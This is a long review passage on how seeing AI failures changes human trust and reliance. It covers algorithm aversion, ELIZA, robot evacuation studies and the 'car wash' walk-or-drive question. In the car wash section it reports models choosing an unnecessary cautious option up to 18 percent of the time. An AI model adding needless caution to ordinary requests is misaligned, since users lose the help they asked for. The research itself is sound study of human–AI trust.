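The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two parents had asked the same thing in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. They had other parents rate how useful each answer was. Separately, they had parents estimate the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. They used these ratings to pick five pairs in which the two answers were equally useless but one was much more reasonable than the other.

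The experiment included 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. Everyone saw three good answers from Dewey followed by two failures. Of the participants, 451 saw the more reasonable failures and 454 saw the less reasonable ones. After each answer, participants estimated how often Dewey answers correctly and rated their trust in it.

Estimated accuracy and trust both fell after the failures, but the drops were 80 percent and 75 percent larger, respectively, in the group that saw unreasonable failures. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or a link to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the following three weeks, 3.3 percent of the reasonable-failure group and 1.3 percent of the unreasonable-failure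 group asked Dewey at least one question.

The choice of link is stronger evidence than the later use. The percentages for later use represent only about 15 and 6 people, and the difference is barely significant (*p* = 0.045, compared with 0.005 for the link). The trial's public registration, *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024), also lists the choice of link, the accuracy estimates and the trust ratings as main outcomes, and later use as a secondary outcome that the researchers could study only if the website shared its data.

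This is the clearest evidence that the oddness of a failure lowers trust, apart from its consequences for the user. The Berlin experiments on automated aids could not show this because their failures were ordinary. At least one group here must also have trusted Dewey too much or too little, because the two groups trusted the same chatbot to different degrees. The group with less trust was probably further from the truth, since users rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. But these participants had just watched Dewey fail two times out of five, so some doubt was reasonable without other information.

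### When easy errors make people perform worse

Lower trust does the most harm when it makes people reject good advice. The parenting experiment didn't measure that, but an older experiment on automation did. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid. For some participants the aid missed targets only on difficult trials, and for others it missed them on easy trials, where people could see the mistake for themselves. On difficult trials, people who had seen the easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often.

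This made them perform worse overall than people whose aid had failed only on difficult trials, and they began to report targets on weaker evidence. A second experiment also included false alarms, in which the aid reported a target that wasn't there. False alarms and misses had similar effects, so the ease of the trial seems to have mattered more than the type of mistake.

These results fit human projection closely, although they appeared 16 years before ChatGPT. When the aid failed at something participants found easy, they assumed it would also be bad at anything harder. The aid did not converse, so people can apply human standards of difficulty to a machine even without a chatbot's human-like cues. Such cues may still strengthen the habit, as Dreyfuss and Raux report more all-or-nothing delegation when they gave an AI a name and a human-like presentation. The finding about easy errors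 is somewhat uncertain, however, because a 2026 test produced a null result.

Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators exactly where the automation is limited so that they could judge when it would outperform them, but a clip of an AI miscounting the letters in a word shows viewers only one limit.

### Algorithm aversion

Even ordinary mistakes can put people off using a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who see an algorithm err abandon it more readily than they abandon a human who errs. In their first study, 361 people and a statistical model each predicted how well business students had done on their course, using information from the students' applications. Some participants saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some saw the results for 15 of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose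 whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not seen its results. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves, although those errors were larger than the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted where each American state ranked, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing airline passengers. Human errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the model's. In every condition of all five studies, people would have earned more on average by choosing the model.

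Across the five studies, 83 percent of participants who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these participants were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the remaining study, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

In the first study, seeing the model's errors corrected much of people's overconfidence in it, but they still overestimated its accuracy. People who hadn't seen the model perform thought that about 47 percent of its predictions would land within five percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen only the model's results thought 28 percent would. The true figure was about 18 percent, judging by the bonuses the model would have earned.

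They chose badly because they misjudged their own accuracy even more than the model's. The same group thought that about 33 percent of their own predictions would be that close, but only about 14 percent were. Seeing the model fail had lowered their opinion of the model but not of their own judgment. After a similar demonstration, a chatbot user might have a more accurate view of the chatbot's legal knowledge and still make worse decisions, because they went back to relying on half-remembered law.

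Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people to compare the model with a human forecaster. Participants thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes, and the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. To people with those beliefs, an obvious mistake by a machine looks especially bad, because they didn't expect it and see no reason to think it will go away. Assuming that a chatbot's failures will persist would be a poor guess, since developers have removed many well-known ones within a year or two.

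Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and they describe earlier results as mixed. Algorithm aversion is therefore not a general dislike of machines. The two findings are consistent if people start with high expectations of algorithms and lose them when they see mistakes. Dietvorst's participants did begin with more confidence in the model than in themselves. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Users can usually edit what a chatbot writes, so aversion may be milder there than with a forecast they must accept or reject whole.

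### Blaming one algorithm for another's failure

A demonstration shows how one product behaved on one day, but viewers may apply the lesson to AI in general. Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), using news stories about government services. In one study, people read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated it. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations too.

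On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the Kentucky algorithm and 4.84 for the Kentucky employee. Longoni and colleagues also tested a nationally representative American sample, which read about errors in social security payments, and people who worked or had trained in technology, who read about false accusations of fraud. The gap was about half a point in both groups. In a further study, scores on a quiz about AI and algorithms made no difference to the effect, so knowing more about the technology does not seem to reduce it.

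The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all alike. Participants rated algorithms as much more similar to each other than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. When the researchers told participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that these had little in common, the gap almost disappeared (4.64 for the algorithm, 4.45 for the person). This is good evidence that perceived similarity matters, but the instruction nearly told participants what to answer. The gap also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help.

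All these participants had read about a failure, so the studies compare opinions of algorithms and people after a failure but don't measure how much those opinions had changed. One version told everyone that 35 to 40 percent of benefit calculations are inaccurate, and the gap remained. Different starting expectations are therefore unlikely to explain all of it.

Generalising from one algorithm to another is more reasonable for chatbots than for state benefit systems. Chatbots from different companies are trained on similar text and mostly process it as tokens, so a letter-counting error in one was once decent evidence of the same error in the rest, but it stopped being good evidence as the systems diverged. In December 2025, Dataconomy reported a letter-counting error by GPT-5.2. A viewer who generalised from it to all chatbots would have been wrong even about letter counting, since several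 rivals got "strawberry" right.

This kind of distrust can cost people money. Longoni and colleagues told pregnant women and parents of children under 18 that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated a cash benefit for families, then asked how likely they would be to apply for the benefit if they needed it. Their willingness was about one point lower on a seven-point scale when an algorithm would handle their own claim. Participants were only saying what they would do if they were in need, and real hardship might well overcome their reluctance. Still, people who failed to claim money they were owed would lose more from their distrust than a parent who read an article instead of asking Dewey.

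### When lower trust is the right response

Defenders of demonstrations can reply that some of this lost trust was undeserved. Dreyfuss and Raux partly agree, and decline to call human projection a bias. A typical user knows little about how an AI works or which tasks resemble its training, so it is natural, and may be fully rational, to start from how a person would do. Someone who learned about each task separately would avoid false lessons but would learn more slowly, and might miss out on a useful tool in the meantime.

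A stronger reason to lower trust is that odd failures are hard to predict. Two systems might each give 1,000 answers and get 100 wrong, with one system's errors all among the 200 questions people find hardest and the other's scattered evenly. A user who checks only the 200 hardest questions will catch all 100 of the first system's errors but only about 20 of the second's, and will act on the other 80 or so wrong answers. The systems are equally accurate, yet the user should rely less on the one with scattered errors, or check it more widely. An odd failure is evidence that a system's errors are scattered, so a user who sees one is right to trust the system less on tasks that look safe.

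Whether a loss of trust should change what a user does also depends on the stakes. If a right answer gains the user 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, acting on an unchecked answer is worthwhile only when it has a better than 90 percent chance of being right. A user whose estimate falls from 92 to 88 percent after an odd error should stop acting on unchecked answers. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the threshold is 50 percent, and the same fall in trust should not change what the user does. The Michigan system in one of Longoni and colleagues' news stories wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. After a failure like that, it is sensible for people in other states to want a human to check the decision, even if their own state's software has nothing in common with Michigan's.

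These arguments justify more checking, and sometimes refusing to use a system for dangerous tasks, but they don't justify all the distrust seen in the experiments. Dewey's answers came from a vetted list, so a misunderstanding did little harm beyond wasting a parent's time. A parent asking about car seats can also recognise an answer about baby food as useless more easily than an unhelpful answer about car seats, so the odder failure was safer in that respect. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the machine's errors were smaller on average than those of the humans people chose instead, and unpredictability was no reason to prefer the humans.

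The results of Madhavan and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with this reply. Their participants might have had good reason to be wary of an aid that missed obvious targets. But they were also wary of it on the difficult trials, where they needed the most help, and gave fewer correct answers as a result.

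## The view that trust survives visible failures

Some researchers doubt that seeing a machine fail does much to change how far people trust it, though the optimists and the researchers who worry about undertrust agree that it does. The doubters argue that people respond socially to anything that holds a conversation, automatically, before thinking about what it is. On this view, knowing about the machine's mistakes may change what people say about it, but the social response returns with the next conversation. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal.

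### ELIZA

The classic example is ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in a 1966 paper. ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence according to fixed rules. In its best-known role, it imitated a psychotherapist and might respond to a remark about someone's mother by asking for more about the family, though it had no representation of what a mother is.

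Weizenbaum opened the paper by writing that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, its magic crumbles and people see a mere collection of procedures. Many later demonstrations rest on the same hope. But *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) quotes his remark that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and his warning that this was dangerous because people might then trust its judgement.

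Ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum was much less hopeful about explanation. He recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program. When she tried it, she typed only a few exchanges before asking him to leave the room. He concluded that even brief contact with a fairly simple program could cause powerful delusions in normal people.

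"Delusions" is too strong a word for this story. Someone typing about her private life might want her employer out of the room even if she thought of the program as a kind of diary. Confiding in a program is also different from relying on its advice. And although Weizenbaum's secretary knew how ELIZA worked, she had not just seen it make an absurd mistake. The story is good evidence that people can know what a chatbot is and still talk to it as they would to a person, but it is weak evidence about trust after a failure.

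### Why the response may be automatic

Reinecke and colleagues offer two reasons why people might see a mind in a chatbot without deciding to. One is evolutionary. When the grass rustles, ignoring a real lion is far worse than running from the wind. If running needlessly does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real lion does 1,000, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above about 1 in 1,000. People descended from those who ran would see agents in many places where there are none.

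The other reason is that conversation is an especially strong sign of a mind. In one experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. When the box later turned to one side, the infants looked in the same direction, as they do with people but not with ordinary objects. Infants of that age have no theory of how machines work. If adults respond to chatbots through the same mechanism, correcting their beliefs about how chatbots work might not change that response.

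But another experiment in the same paper suggests that beliefs do matter. Volunteers walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, though there were none. The researchers had told some of them that the chance of meeting one was 95 percent and others that it was 5 percent. Those given the higher figure "saw" more beings, and this expectation had a larger effect than whether the forest was clear or misty. If the tendency depends so much on what people have just heard, a demonstration could change it too.

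Reinecke and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They call the tendency to anthropomorphise chatbots "seemingly irresistible", yet they propose that teachers explain how language models work and then show students an AI-written analysis of *Hamlet* that discusses a scene Shakespeare never wrote. They compare this to inoculation because students see a small amount of false information and learn that it is false. They have not tested the idea on chatbots, although similar methods have made people less susceptible to misinformation about climate change and vaccines.

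Even if people can't help seeing a mind in an AI, that doesn't determine how much they trust it. Adults can't help seeing a mind in a four-year-old, but they don't trust the child to manage their finances. The sceptical view holds only if people who see an AI fail keep trusting or relying on it, as well as seeing a mind in it.

### Errors that people did not notice

People who keep relying on a machine after it makes a mistake may not have noticed the mistake, may have excused it and trust the machine as much as before, or may trust the machine less but use it anyway. A demonstration that points out the error fixes the first problem. Only the other two are therefore evidence against such demonstrations, though all three are easily cited as proof that trust survives failure.

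Much of the recent evidence concerns unnoticed errors. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) ran an online experiment with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a very conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

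Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain that a conversational style made people less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. This fits the idea that people respond to style before they weigh content, and it is worrying that the effect holds even for claims as bad as the one about ginger. A letter-counting error might lead people to apply the heuristic again by reminding them that they are dealing with a machine, but the experiment did not include one.

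Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the reply. Some had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others were given a button that checked the claim against evidence, which some had to click before continuing and the rest could click if they chose. Clicking the button lowered people's trust in the assistant, but the icon alone did not. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. The compulsory button is the fairer test, because people who choose to check a claim may be more suspicious to begin with.

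The Berlin engineering students who only heard a warning about their automated aid also did worse than those who saw it fail. In both experiments, finding a particular error had more effect than a general warning, which had little. Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the claims, so we can't tell from their results whether anyone would have acted on those claims. But the results are better evidence for pointing out errors than against it.

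In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how wrong AI answers affect people who get no sign that the answers are wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some also received advice from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

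When no money was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 percent. Since the AI group answered more questions and still got fewer right, the advice must have led some people away from correct answers. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. In the only one of the five experiments that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 out of 100 without the AI to 75.9 with it.

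Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for typing "I don't know". In the experiment that reminded them of these payments before every question, people asked for the AI's advice 4.5 times out of six on average, down from 5.3 without the money, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 percent. They still declined only 8 percent of the questions and got about 76 percent wrong, so they lost about 6 cents a question (0.16 × 10 − 0.76 × 10). People without the AI lost about half a cent a question, and declining every question would have avoided any loss.

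Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants couldn't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they often answered correctly, except on the hardest one. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect good advice about films. The experiments show how much damage unnoticed errors can do and how little a small fine helps, but they don't show anyone trusting an AI after learning that it had failed.

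Jones and colleagues separated these situations by telling only some participants the right answers. In their second experiment, nobody learned the right answers. A chatbot that had argued for a wrong answer in each of its first four conversations persuaded people 89 percent of the time in the fifth, compared with 90 percent for one that had been right every time. Participants followed both about equally often even though they were somewhat more suspicious of the always-wrong one. On a seven-point scale of how often the chatbot had said something wrong, they gave it 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0.

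People can miss failures even when they aren't buried in fluent text. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) built a computer game in which a robot guided people through a maze. The researchers dropped several kinds of failure after pilot tests because players couldn't tell that the robot had failed. When the robot searched the whole maze except the part with the exit, some players followed it for more than 15 minutes.

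### Errors that people excused

People who notice an error may decide that it doesn't matter much. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) investigated whether they do this more readily when a machine resembles a person. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents declined less. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience, and it was greater when participants faced more uncertainty.

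Resilience here means a smaller loss of trust. The difference between the agents also largely disappeared when they behaved in human-like ways intended to repair trust. Chatbots readily apologise when a user corrects them, and this may help them keep the user's trust whether or not they have a name and a face.

One plausible explanation for resilience is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect but expect humans to make occasional mistakes, so an error by a human-like agent surprises them less. If so, trust should be least resilient to the non-humanlike failures that demonstrations use. A user can excuse a chatbot for confusing two dates, because people do that too, but it is harder to excuse counting two r's in "strawberry", a mistake people rarely make. De Visser and colleagues tested declining reliability, not odd errors, so this prediction remains a guess.

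It is also unclear how robust the effect is. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was entirely correct at first and entirely wrong by the end. Trust fell at different rates for the different agents, but there was little evidence of resilience in any of them. Each participant worked with all four agents, which may have led people to judge them by a common standard, so the replication doesn't refute the original result. Still, it makes trust resilience weak support for the claim that human-like machines keep people's trust whatever they do.

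Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, came closer to demonstrating failure by showing people ten of a language model's answers to the same question at once. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers can differ. Chatbots usually show only one, which can make the answer look more settled than it is. The researchers thought that seeing ten would remind people that they were dealing with a machine and make them trust it less where the answers disagreed.

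They gave 19 people at their university answers from GPT-4 in three formats: a single answer, ten answers side by side, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. Each participant worked on one question throughout. After each format, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted the system and how human-like it seemed.

One of the questions was a puzzle about three girls from different families. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Olive has a sister, and the other two have brothers. The task is to work out which girl has an elder brother, and the answer must be Clarissa. In one set of ten answers that the paper reproduces, eight began with Keira's name, and several of those continued with a statement that her brother must be younger than she is. Few people who recognized that Keira's brother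 must be younger would still name her as the girl with an elder brother.

The format had no significant effect on trust or anthropomorphism. In interviews, though, some participants drew the conclusion the researchers hoped for. One said that many different answers would make them think "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another decided that the model was poor at logic but good at summarising information, which is the kind of specific judgement a good demonstration should produce.

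Others took the variety as a good sign. A participant who had asked who invented the lightbulb said the ten answers provided more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not", and showed that the system was very capable. One who worked on the puzzle rated the answers as very lifelike because they were all different. Another pointed out that a person asked the same thing ten times will also vary the wording. These participants noticed the variation, as the researchers intended, but interpreted it in the system's favor. Like these students, experts can explain away demonstrations of AI risk.

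Agreement between answers could mislead people too. Anyone who settled the puzzle by majority vote would have chosen Keira. One participant saw the same basic answer ten times and inferred that the model was probably drawing on a reliable source. But ten answers from one model are not independent, because whatever led the model to one wrong answer is likely to lead it to the same one again.

The lack of a significant effect is, by itself, weak evidence of no effect. With 19 people, a comparison between two formats would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a change in how answers appear on a screen. Many of the participants were studying computer science, and on average the group had little tendency to anthropomorphise, so there was not much for the ten answers to reduce. Nobody told them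 which answers were wrong. The interviews are more useful than the statistics because they show that people can see a machine's inconsistency and think more highly of the machine for it.

### Lower trust without lower reliance

The most famous evidence for this view comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 people each follow a robot to a meeting room, and the robot performed badly for half of them. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* explains that it could lead people into the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one. Participants then shut the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

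When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost.

In further small trials, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but people still followed it in the emergency. They began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Most of the people it directed to a dark room with no visible exit did not leave the way they had come in.

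These results are striking, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial loss of trust. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about 5 percent of the time. Everyone in the other group followed the robot too, so the experiment could not reveal a small loss of reliance. Participants may also have suspected that the fire was part of the study, or assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger.

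It is also hard to tell from their behaviour whether these people had excused the robot's mistake or had lost trust in it and followed it anyway. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, and one of them, Alan Wagner, thinks that people believe robots know more than they really do. If he is right, participants may have thought that a robot that was bad at finding meeting rooms would still know the way out of a fire. But someone with little faith in the robot might also follow it because they were in a smoky corridor and nothing else was offering directions.

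The same team got nearly the opposite result in the maze game. Players chose whether to use the robot in a first round, saw how it performed, and chose again before a second round. A bad robot either took about 90 seconds to find the exit, compared with 30 for a good one, or stopped in a corner that had no exit. Robinette and colleagues report that poor performance cut self-reported trust by 53 percent. Players who said they trusted the robot also tended to choose to use it, with a correlation of 0.745, where 1 would mean that the two always matched. Players answered the trust question after actually choosing whether to use the robot, so some may have adjusted their answer to fit their choice.

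The settings differ in ways that could explain this. Players of the game chose in advance, with time to think, and the robot's second task was the same as its first. People in the building had to decide on the spot, and the robot had failed at a different task. Someone who has watched a clip of a chatbot miscounting letters, and later uses one for a legal document due in an hour, is in some ways closer to the people in the building.

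Jones and colleagues provide clearer evidence that people can keep relying on a chatbot after they stop trusting it, because they measured both reliance and trust. In their first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, so those with the always-wrong chatbot had seen it be wrong four times in a row before the fifth conversation. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right chatbot, and rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7. In the fifth conversation, it still persuaded 61 percent of them. They had been unsure of their answers to that question, and the researchers calculated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. The question had only two possible answers, so given the chatbot's record, it would have been more sensible to choose the one it did not recommend.

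Even here, though, the exposed errors made the chatbot much less persuasive, since the always-right chatbot persuaded 95 percent of participants. The errors had a larger effect when people could rely on their own knowledge. In the third experiment, the last question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the always-wrong chatbot persuaded only 21 percent.

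That experiment also tested whether conversation protects a machine from the effects of its mistakes, as the automatic-response view would predict. Some participants saw only a line stating which answer the AI recommended, with no conversation. Overall, conversations persuaded 42 percent of people, compared with 17 percent for the bare recommendations. But a bad record reduced the influence of both. With feedback, the bare recommendations persuaded 25 percent of people when the AI had always been right and 6 percent when it had always been wrong. On the researchers' main test, that decline was not significantly smaller than the one for conversations. Conversation seems to have given the chatbot more initial influence without making people ignore its errors.

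## The view that odd failures reveal little about ability

On the fourth view, many demonstrations of AI failures mislead people by treating one wrong answer as a sign of low ability in general, so it can be reasonable to dismiss them. Someone who keeps trusting a chatbot after seeing it make an absurd mistake is not necessarily careless, because the mistake may be poor evidence of how well it does the tasks they use it for.

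One problem is that people who make demonstrations usually search for a failure and show only what they find. Suppose a system gets 1 percent of simple questions wrong. Someone who tries 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the system gets 10 percent wrong, the chance is practically 100 percent. So a viewer who sees one mistake, and doesn't know how many questions were tried, learns almost nothing about which of these systems made it.

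### What a system knows and what it does

A wrong answer may also come from the form of the test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists rely on it when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

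Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one case he describes, people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a picture collapsed when the patch shrank below a critical size. The accuracy of image classifiers declined gradually, which looked like a deep difference, but the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. When another team used patches chosen to suit the classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

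Some differences remain under a fairer test. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial but nine image-recognition networks did at close to chance level. Even this gap may have been smaller than it looked. Earlier researchers had suggested that networks need feedback connections for visual reasoning tasks, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, concluded that networks might not need them.

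Miscounting letters is an obvious candidate for a performance failure, since tokenisation hides the letters from the model. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* also cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra task demands can mask a model's abilities. But anyone can excuse any failure this way, so the excuse is convincing only if the ability appears once somebody removes the suspected obstacle. The excuse also matters less to users than to psychologists, because someone who acts on a wrong answer is no better off if the model would have answered a differently worded question correctly.

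### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, even though he would need the car there to wash it.

A few days later Opper, a company that provides access to AI models, asked 53 of them the question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 answered "walk" on the first try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five answered "drive" every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave a mix of answers.

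These results would make a strange ranking of ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right ten times out of ten. GPT-5 was right seven times, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Sonar chose driving at the first attempt, but only because it had calculated that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking causes more pollution than driving. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but chose walking.

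Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 really lacked the knowledge it seemed to lack. The model recommended walking in all 20 trials of a version of the question that put the car wash 100 metres away. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, it corrected itself in 19 of them, but that question practically supplies the answer. In a more informative test, Jo told the model to describe the situation and state the task before recommending anything. It then recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials, though it had received no new facts about the car. The task it stated was mainly about the car in those 17 trials and about the person in the other three. This is one model and one question, but a performance explanation needs evidence of this kind.

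### What the distance does

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined the failure more closely by varying the distance. They used seven models whose weights are public, so that they could calculate the exact probability of each answer. They scored each prompt as the log probability of "walk" minus the log probability of "drive", so a positive score means that the model is more likely to answer "walk". They calculated this score for a car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near, each at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres.

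If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. No model showed that flat pattern. As the distance grew, the car wash score fell in much the same way as the coffee shop score, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The need for the car only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount:

car wash score ≈ coffee shop score − constant.

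In six of the seven models, the constant was too small to overcome the preference for walking short distances. These models switched to driving only when the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. Hiding or changing the distance in the prompt moved every model towards driving, while hiding or changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The size of that difference depended heavily on the replacement text, so the results for varying distances are stronger evidence.

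The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving, but its curve had the same shape. It scored only 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Subtracting the constant, 2.5, gives a car wash score of about −1.6 at that distance, or odds of 5 to 1 in favour of driving. It was right mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with. In Opper's test, which used different wording and asked for written reasons, the model was right once in ten attempts. A viewer could therefore have seen it pass or fail depending on which test they saw.

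### Right answers can mislead too

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test without considering the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a tiny change removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, they replaced a couch with a lamp, which is easier to carry. They scored each model by how often it chose the more cautious option when that was necessary, minus how often it chose that option when it wasn't. A model that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that ignores the requirement scores 0.

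Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was necessary, but also 18 percent of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only one of the ten models to score slightly higher. All the models chose caution when it was unnecessary more often than they failed to choose it when it was necessary, so a test that counts only the second kind of error overstates how well they all perform.

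These versions, available in July 2026, still made mistakes on the original kind of question. When something had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for other hidden requirements. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

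Models do worse on questions designed to trip them up. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that hid an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and rejected the plan 54.8 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues selected requests that made a model fail, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

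Sometimes a model mentioned the problem and still helped with the plan. Wu and colleagues took those cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. Over 90 percent of the failures disappeared, and they conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but fail to apply it. However, the follow-up covered only cases where the model had already mentioned the problem. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, never mentioned it in about 60 percent of its answers to the full test, and those answers were not investigated.

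### The same question put to people

Defenders of AI often respond to such examples by saying that people would fail too. Opper checked this with Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements online. Of about 10,000 people who chose between the same two answers, 71.5 percent chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten attempts.

That figure is hard to trust. Two companies with services to sell ran the comparison, and Wunderlich describes no check that participants were paying attention. He also writes that they had "no time to think". If everyone who read the question properly chose driving and everyone else clicked at random, 57 percent of the participants must have clicked at random, since half of them would have chosen driving by chance. That would make the sample very careless. Otherwise, some people read the question and made the same mistake as the models.

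Li and colleagues' trained raters chose the necessary option in 96.5 percent of judgements on comparable questions. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed. Still, the two figures together suggest that attentive people rarely make this kind of mistake and that hurried people may make it quite often.

So the car wash failure is less alien than it looks, at least compared with someone tapping a button on a phone. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for measuring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. People who share screenshots of AI mistakes mostly compare them with what they imagine they would have said themselves, and seldom with a sample of human answers.

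### What people see in fooling images

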